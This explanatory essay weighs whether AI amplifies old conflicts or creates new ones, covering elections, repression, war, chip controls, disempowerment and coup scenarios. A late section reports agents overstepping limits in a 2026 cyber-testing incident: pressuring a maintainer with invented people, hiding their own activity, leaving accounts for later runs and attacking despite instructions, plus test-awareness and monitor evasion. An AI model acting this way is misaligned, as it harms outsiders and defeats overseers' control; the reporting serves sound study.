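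Early signs that a technology amplifies existing incentives are a poor basis for a long forecast. Printing also looked like amplification after ten years. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan (2026) accepts part of this objection. *What will be left for us to work on?* defends the framework of AI as normal technology "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In October 2026, Epoch AI's test of whether AI could automate AI research found "not yet", though AI already does a growing share of that work.

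Slow adoption also protects people much less in a conflict than in an office. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. A hospital may need a year to approve new security software, while a ransomware gang can try a new model the afternoon it is released. For misuse, their case depends on whether defenders gain as much as attackers, and on investment in what they call resilience, such as paying people to find security flaws in schools and power grids.

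The evidence on human control is mixed. In a May 2026 post, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues acknowledged mounting evidence of AI agents working for very long periods with little or no help. In October, during another company's safety test, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though no private data leaked. People had decided to run the test, but nobody had decided that the agents should pose as employees. Organisations still choose when to use AI, but they have less control over how an agent carries out a task.

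One of their predictions was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction is close to failing. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters led the best AI systems by 20 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* puts the lead at 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

### AI as a way of using other people's knowledge

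In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, and they too reject the view of AI as an independent agent. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which people can act on without knowing the details. A language model does something similar with text, so a person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

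On this view, many disputes about AI continue old ones. Writers and publishers need each other, but each wants to pay the other as little as possible. A company whose model was trained on most published writing can bargain from a much stronger position than any newspaper owner could. Farrell and colleagues don't conclude that the effects will be small. Print and markets helped transform whole societies, and people took a long time to build institutions, such as libel law and deposit insurance, that limited the damage.

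Later evidence counts against some of their technical claims. They wrote that large models tend to be least accurate in situations unlike their training data, but Claude's attack on HAWK used a flaw that human experts had missed. The comparison with markets still holds, because a market can restructure a society without being an agent. It fits less well when a system works on a task by itself for days, which prices and library catalogues don't do.

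### The falling price of skilled mental work

AI lowers the cost of skilled mental work, such as writing a program, translating a speech or picking out a lorry in a satellite image. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests. It fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

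Other methods give much smaller figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for model quality, and found that it roughly halved each year. Zhu also looked at what buyers pay per completed task.

| What is measured | Yearly change |
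|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score (Roodman and Bye) | Falls 13-fold |
| Price of a fixed level of performance (*The Price of Progress*) | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | Falls by about half |
| Posted price of the same model (Zhu) | Falls by about a tenth |
| Cost of a completed task (Zhu) | Has stopped falling |

The last figure is flat because newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and the extra steps have offset the fall in the price of each step.

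Which measure applies depends on the conflict. A fraudster who needs a passable letter in Portuguese needs only a fixed level of skill, so the 13-fold figure applies, and a fraud that lost money last year may make money this year. Two armies or two hedge funds have to outdo each other, so each keeps buying the best model available. Their bills may not fall at all, and if both buy the same model, neither gains an advantage.

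### Who can use it

Access is wide, but the newest systems reach some people first. The strongest models run on their developers' computers, and developers can refuse customers. Other companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the best models.

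Governments can also cut off access. Lawfare reports that the US government shut down public access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, over a security vulnerability that Anthropic said was common in openly available models. Such a step is useful mainly as a delay. A few months' lead matters a lot to someone repairing security flaws before criminals find them, but very little to a campaign making advertisements, for which last year's model is good enough.

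### Do the able gain most?

Toyama's law predicts that equal access to AI will help capable people more. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) found the opposite in a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

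In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Nicholas Otis and colleagues found a pattern closer to Toyama's. They gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average it had no clear effect. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. Judging by the chat records, struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems. Simple multiplication can't explain why some people ended up worse off, as was also true of computers in badly run schools.

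The difference is most likely due to how much of the task the AI did. A support agent received a usable answer to a specific question from a system that had learned from the best agents' conversations. A shopkeeper in Nairobi received a list of suggestions and still had to judge which were sensible, find the money and carry them out. The best support agents also lost their advantage over other agents, because their employer could now share their knowledge with everyone else.

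Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for employees, so someone still has to notice the mistakes, which favours people who know the subject. But Claude's attack on HAWK needed no specialist supervision. As models do more of a task without help, a user's skill should matter less and the money to run many copies should matter more. Toyama's prediction could then fail for individuals but still hold for companies and states.

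### Elections

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The multiple is so large mainly because groups spent so little in 2024, about $60,000 as implied by these figures. About 90 percent of the 2026 advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

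These sums also mostly pay for showing advertisements, a cost AI does not reduce. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) found that at least $19.7 million had been spent on AI advertisements by late May, about 1 percent of all advertising spending in races for Congress and governor. By early September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 such advertisements and just under $80 million in spending on them. The project calls its figures undercounts because it relies on news reports, disclaimers and its own staff to spot AI advertisements. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos in one count carried no disclosure.

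Most of this looks like an old practice made easier. The Texas Tribune (2026) calls AI "just another tool" for spreading falsehoods, though a faster and more accessible one. PolitiFact describes advertisements in which a lifelike imitation of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, declares that Jesus was a radical feminist. Campaigns have long attributed false statements to opponents, but voters used to be able to tell an actor from the candidate. Epoch AI found that American adults identified images from early versions of one AI generator about 71 percent of the time, but only 54 percent for models released since 2025, which is little better than guessing.

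Democrats and Republicans adopted AI in different ways. Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos because they expected voters to resent them. Democrats had an advantage in less visible tools for fundraising and research. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reports that one progressive fund had invested $50 million in campaign technology since 2017, while a Republican counterpart had announced a single investment of $50,000. Spending on advertisements is therefore a poor measure of which party gained more from AI overall.

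Direct conversation may matter more than video. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, since donors may be glad they gave, but the result makes the prediction look doubtful.

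A persuasive AI system can only influence people who pay attention to it. Yamil Velez and colleagues, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 points. Few voters volunteer for such a conversation with a campaign, so attention remains scarce, as it did when the internet made publishing cheap.

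If both parties can run equally good persuaders at the same low cost, the contest model predicts that their chances won't change. Campaigns that relied on having more volunteers or better speechwriters have the most to lose. Fabricated video favors the attacker, who needs only one convincing clip, while the victim has to reach the same viewers with a correction. At least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. So far, AI seems mostly to have changed the scale of campaigning in the midterms, and nobody has shown that it decided a race.

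### Repression

The best evidence on repression comes from facial recognition, although it predates today's language models. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras to go with it in the quarter after unrest in their area.

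The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues looked at weather that makes protests more likely, and found that the same weather led to less unrest where the authorities had already invested heavily in facial recognition. This evidence is indirect, because those places may also have strengthened their policing in other ways. The contracts helped the suppliers too, who produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning one. In later work on exports, Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China.

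The Chinese government kept the same aims and stayed in power, which fits strong amplification. But the best choice for a potential protester may have changed. A person in a crowd of thousands used to be fairly safe because the police could not identify everybody. With cameras, the police can let a demonstration end peacefully and visit the participants later. Phones had made it easier for people to see that others would join a protest, but a large crowd now offers less protection.

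Protesters can't use facial recognition in the same way, because the state holds the identity photographs and controls most of the cameras. But the technology is most useful against small groups, since a government that can identify a hundred thousand protesters still has to decide how to respond to them. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions. The police traced many of the protesters afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

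### War

AI increased the speed of the bombing in the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, but it did not create the war, because the two countries had been enemies since 1979. Maven, a military system from the company Palantir, uses AI to combine satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and to suggest targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

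The saving in labour may be even larger. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that an American army unit of about 20 people, using Maven in exercises, matched the output of the targeting staff of about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Checking targets still takes a lot of work, even though finding them no longer does. If an officer needs one hour to confirm that a building is still what the records say, a thousand targets would take 1,000 hours, or about 42 officers working around the clock for a day. A commander who cuts the staff to 20 has to check less carefully or strike more slowly. Planners had presumably picked many of the Iranian targets well before the war, which would have left more time for checking, but that helps only if somebody rechecks old entries.

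One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had released no findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. Even so, that decision can mean little if the human has only a minute to make it, which is the main weakness of Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about control.

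Bombing as many targets as possible on the first day is an old strategy, so for the United States the change was mostly in scale. The change matters more for a weaker country, whose missile launchers may not survive long enough to fire. Such a country has more reason to hide its weapons, spread them out or use them early, and early use could make a crisis more dangerous.

AI does not always favour the richer side. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar reports that drones that steer themselves to the target hit it 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for manually controlled drones. Jamming the radio link had been one of the cheapest defences, but it does little against a drone that no longer needs the link. Both Russia and Ukraine are developing such drones, so their clearest effect is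 to make jamming less useful to both.

### The United States and China

American and Chinese leaders were competing for military and economic influence long before advanced AI became important to either. AI gave the United States a way to put pressure on China, because a handful of companies, nearly all in America or allied countries, design and make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. In October 2022 the American government restricted sales of both to China.

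The restrictions have limited the amount of computing in China more than the quality of its models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, which is in Tennessee. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, but running millions of copies of a model still takes a great many chips.

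That difference could matter more as agents improve. Stewart cites an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 170 million copies of a leading model at once. If a country's output of research or cyberattacks comes to depend on how many agents it can run, a shortage of chips will weaken it even if its models are nearly as good as its rivals'.

The controls changed the best strategy for Chinese companies, which would otherwise have bought American chips. Some now use Huawei's, and others seem to have found ways around the rules. In the fifteen months to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. Stewart says the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. American companies also have reason to resist strict controls.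 In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China one of its more powerful chips if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

China controls bottlenecks too, especially in rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. It began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, and some foreign car factories soon ran short. But China may have more to lose in a long struggle over supplies. Of every $1,000 that Chinese buyers spend, $15.20 goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States.

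In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover companies that install restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners who use those models through a website or an app. It also exempts technology already released as open source. A foreign company could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model, but only from a server that the Chinese government could order its owner to switch off.

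## Arguments that advanced AI creates new conflicts

The United States and China would be rivals without AI, but some researchers expect AI also to start conflicts that would not otherwise exist. Their arguments mostly concern systems more capable than today's, so they depend a good deal on premises that nobody can yet test directly, though the historical cases are relevant to some of them.

### If nobody needs people's work

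*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People exert some influence on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they may exert more simply by being needed. A government funded by taxes on skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on human police has to avoid orders the police would refuse. If AI did this work, governments would lose these incentives, even if elections went on as before.

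*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this with the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the rich. A family that owns a car factory today has to hire workers, sell cars and pay taxes before it can buy food and clothing. With good enough robots, the factory could make machines that grow the family's food and clean its house, and the family would have no wages to pay and no sales to be taxed. Carvalho calls this outcome a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be catastrophic.

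The argument assumes that people have influence because others need them. History only partly supports this. Conscripts in the age of railways gained from being needed, but enslaved cotton workers, who were also needed, did not. Pensioners do little paid work, yet public pensions take about 8 percent of national output in the average OECD country, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil in 1969. Political scientists still disagree about the resource curse. Michael Ross found that oil has helped autocracies survive since about 1980, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over much longer periods, found no such effect.

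Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that Norway still needs human soldiers, officials and nurses, so we can't infer from it what votes would be worth in a state that needed none of them. But then there is no direct evidence for the premise, as they more or less accept when they write that nobody has seen such a society.

Another premise is that AI will take over most of the work. American workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, through electrification and the spread of computers. Carvalho thinks this record may be a poor guide, because earlier machines mostly took over physical tasks and people moved to mental ones. Once machines do the mental tasks too, people may have no other kind of work to move to. Like the ruler's missiles, AI would remove most of people's leverage even if it were only nearly as good as they are.

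Today's models are still some way from that on hard-to-check work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked several to design new tests for its researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

Households do about 70 percent of the spending in the American economy, but they can do it mainly because they earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as wages shrink, companies will produce more for whoever still has money, such as other companies building data centres. This is one response to the objection that businesses will always need customers.

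The argument doesn't require anyone in charge to be malicious. A company that keeps people checking every decision would lose business to one that doesn't, and governments would face similar pressure from their rivals.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This may be the best objection to them. People who lost their jobs early would still have votes, and voters have stopped useful technologies before. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, during an energy crisis. *Generalized Disruption* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2025) suggests that the pressure on governments to intervene could be unusually strong, because generative AI also threatens well-paid office workers, who have more political influence than lorry drivers.

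Kulveit and colleagues reply that government intervention can move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports displaced workers with monthly payments, the workers depend on the government, but it no longer depends on their taxes. This argument is persuasive for payments that a later government could cut, but less so for company shares that people own outright. Share ownership also depends on courts to enforce it, however.

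Conflict between workers and owners is old, but advanced AI would make the stakes partly new. Workers who strike over pay assume that their employer wants them back. If the dispute is over whether the employer will need people at all, a strike may only speed up their replacement. Most of the conflict would probably come early, while workers still had some leverage to defend, because they could hardly fight without any.

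### Seizing power with few helpers

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and security service tried to take over the government. They gave up within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this kind of obstacle. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

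All three routes require machines to do what the unit in Moscow refused to do, and no government can yet hold a capital city with robots. The plotters would also have to keep a lead in AI, because generals, courts and rival companies would have it too, and in the contest model an equal gain for both sides leaves their chances unchanged. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that access may be very unequal when a coup is attempted. A company's staff can use its newest model before anyone else, and a lead of a few months is much longer than a coup, which usually succeeds or fails within days. They recommend giving several branches of government access to the same capabilities, training models to refuse to help with coups, and having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties.

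Struggles for control of the state are very old. Company executives would be less common contenders, but the East India Company governed much of India with its own army. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and it lost its power in 1858 after many of them rebelled. An army of obedient machines would have removed that danger. The argument therefore describes a change in the best strategy for taking power more than a new conflict.

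### How a fast shift in power can end a peace

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so the political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why they don't agree on a division instead. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which is that a side that is growing stronger can't bind itself to be generous in the future. Robert Powell later showed that the danger of war comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast.

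Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. A war reduces each side's total by 0.1, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. A side with a 0.5 chance of winning expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 from fighting. Equal shares would give each side 5, so if the odds stay even, they have no reason to fight.

Now suppose both know that this side's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 from the second period. In the first period, its rival can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1. After that, the rival has no reason to concede more than the weakened side could expect from fighting over the nine remaining periods, which is 0.2 × 9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

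| Chance of winning from the second period | Most that peace can offer | Value of fighting now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 + 1.7 = 2.7 | 4.9 | Fight |
| 0.45 | 1 + 3.95 = 4.95 | 4.9 | Keep the peace |

The threshold is a probability of about 0.44. Both sides would be better off if they could make a binding promise that each would get 5, but the rival would break any promise that wasn't binding as soon as it could. Even if the rival later conceded the most it would accept before preferring war, the side facing a fall to 0.2 would get only 2.9.

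The outcome in this example depends on how fast the side's chance falls. If it dropped by 0.05 in each period, it would still reach 0.2 in the seventh period, but at every step the rival could offer enough to compensate for the next small loss, and the peace would hold.

German leaders reasoned in roughly this way before 1914, when they expected Russia's army and railways to be much stronger by 1917. But the United States knew after 1945 that it would lose its nuclear monopoly, and it did not attack the Soviet Union before losing it in 1949. Preventive wars are rare, and nuclear weapons have made them far more destructive. If the damage from war were 6 for each side in the example, fighting at even odds would be worth −1, and no expected decline could make it attractive.

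A state that fears falling behind may have less drastic options than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects if the rival seems close to dominance. Sabotage would take fewer resources than an invasion, so a smaller expected decline could justify it, and the victim might retaliate with something worse.

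The same logic applies within a country, where workers who expect machines to take away their leverage have a reason to use it now. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike over pay and automation. Their new contract limits port automation but lasts only six years, and by the time it expires, employers may find it easier to do without the dockworkers.

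### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

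AI is also helping to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI.

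The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both METR and Naam could be right about what they measured, because real work is messier than a test.

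Rapid growth doesn't shift the balance between rivals who improve at the same rate, but it makes any change in their relative timing more important. An example would be one country's lead over another growing from 3.6 months to 7.2.

| | Ratio with a lead of 3.6 months | Ratio with a lead of 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities double every 3.6 months | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Abilities double every two years | 1.1 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

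If these were ratios of effort in Tullock's formula, with a decisiveness of 1, the lagging country's chance of winning would fall from 33 to 20 percent with fast growth, but only from 47 to 45 percent with slow growth. In the ten-period example, only the larger fall would end the peace. A time horizon on software tasks is a poor measure of military power, and armies take years to adopt new technology. The calculation shows only that fast growth could turn a small delay into a large disadvantage, and a government might act on its fear of that disadvantage even if the fear was mistaken.

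Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely. Fearon's other main explanation for war was that each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. A foreign government that can't see how far ahead a company is may assume the worst. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers catch up. A conflict between the United States and China, though, would involve existing rivals and existing stakes. AI could change whether they can keep settling their differences peacefully.

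### When an AI system acts against people

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those runs used the company's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

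AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. But a few agents behaved this way even with correct instructions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. When explicitly told not to attack, it still did in 3 of 25 trials. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. The researchers suspect that training has favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or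 not the evidence supports that reasoning.

An AI system would be more like a party to a conflict, and less like a faulty brake that injures people, if it had aims that outlasted its current task, if it changed its plans in response to its opponents, and if its owner could not simply stop it. People would then need its agreement to settle the dispute.

The agent in the most serious case met one of these conditions. When somebody publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But its aim came from the exercise AISI had set, and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. One agent left messages and working accounts that later agents found and used, which is weak evidence of something that outlasts a single task. Still, the model was closer to a faulty tool, though an unusually resourceful one, since any settlement with the maintainer was up to AISI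 and the companies involved, and nobody needed to consult the model.

The best objection to treating AI as a future opponent is that developers can repair faulty tools. Newer Anthropic models made fewer attacks or none, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. They also warn that a monitor may miss misconduct when the model's own reasoning presents it as harmless. Repairs are likely to be harder if the fault itself tends to make detection difficult. AISI (2026) adds that the problem extends beyond testing, because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision.

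The gap between how AI models answer questions and how they act also weakens one proposed safeguard against coups. A model that answers that it would refuse to help with a coup may not refuse in the middle of a long military task.

If AI systems became parties to a conflict, people might have to bargain with them. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes letting such systems own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose from a fight. Both sides would face a severe commitment problem, because a developer could retrain the system after making a deal, and a system that was growing more capable could break the deal later.

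Agents can create new conflicts well before then. The maintainer had no quarrel with AISI or Anthropic until an agent started one that neither organisation wanted. Ransomware gangs also attack strangers, but a person decides to launch those attacks.

### Governments, AI companies and cryptography

The *New York Times* reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December, but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in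 one country or a few laboratories.

The dispute over publishing cryptography research is almost fifty years old. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) warned a professional society that publishing such research might break export laws, just as Martin Hellman and his students were preparing to present theirs. The NSA then had far more expertise than academic researchers. Now private companies may use AI to find a cryptographic weakness before the NSA does, and they can repeat the search at will. These companies are a new party to the dispute, because a settlement would need their consent. It might also need the consent of companies abroad, which the NSA can't easily ask.

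### Researchers and the makers of their tools

Two disputes in 2026 concerned credit for discoveries. In one, *Live Science* reported in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up a method for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denied seeing the work and said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

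The other dispute concerned Anthropic's announcement that its agents had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the system was essentially the same as an unpublished finding the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

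Scientists have fought over credit at least since Newton and Leibniz both claimed to have invented calculus, but those two had no reason to fear competition from the makers of their writing tools. A researcher who works through an idea with a commercial AI model is sharing it with a company that may be working on the same problem. Online marketplaces are a closer precedent. The European Commission accused Amazon in 2020 of using private data about independent sellers to compete with them, and in 2022 Amazon promised to stop.

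The parties to these disputes have a new relationship, though the stakes are old. That relationship may already have changed some researchers' best strategy, because anyone with a valuable unfinished idea now has a reason to keep it out of commercial tools or to run an open-weight model at home. AI companies would gain from credibly promising not to look at users' ideas, but outsiders can't easily check such a promise because the companies hold the records.

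### Who owns what AI needs

AI gives value to some things that nobody had bothered to claim. Beraja and Yuchtman list online text and pictures, genetic data, recordings of athletes' movements, the air just above city streets, and rubbish that machines could learn to sort. The law is often unclear about who owns these things or who may use them, so Beraja and Yuchtman expect fights over them in court and then in politics.

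Aircraft caused a similar problem. An old legal doctrine gave landowners all the air above their land. During the Second World War, military planes flew so low over Thomas Causby's farm in North Carolina that frightened chickens flew into the walls and died. In 1946 the Supreme Court rejected the old doctrine but held that the government owed Causby compensation for the low flights. Farmers and pilots had no conflict over the sky before there were planes, so both the parties to the dispute and what was at stake were new.

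AI has also created a new kind of conflict over training data. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles without a licence, and OpenAI replied that copyright law allowed this as fair use. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, over the use of Getty's photographs. For generations, newspapers and photographers had defended their copyrights against people who copied or resold their work. An AI company can draw some readers away from a newspaper even if it never publishes the articles its models learned from.

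Courts have begun to rule on how AI companies may obtain and use copyrighted books. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. The ruling gave AI companies a reason to buy or license the books they train on, at least where a court can find out how they got them.

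AI companies now also have output of their own to protect. A developer can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and inexpensive model in January 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. Beraja and Yuchtman call it ironic that OpenAI, which had defended its use of other people's text, was now trying to stop another company from learning from its models' text.
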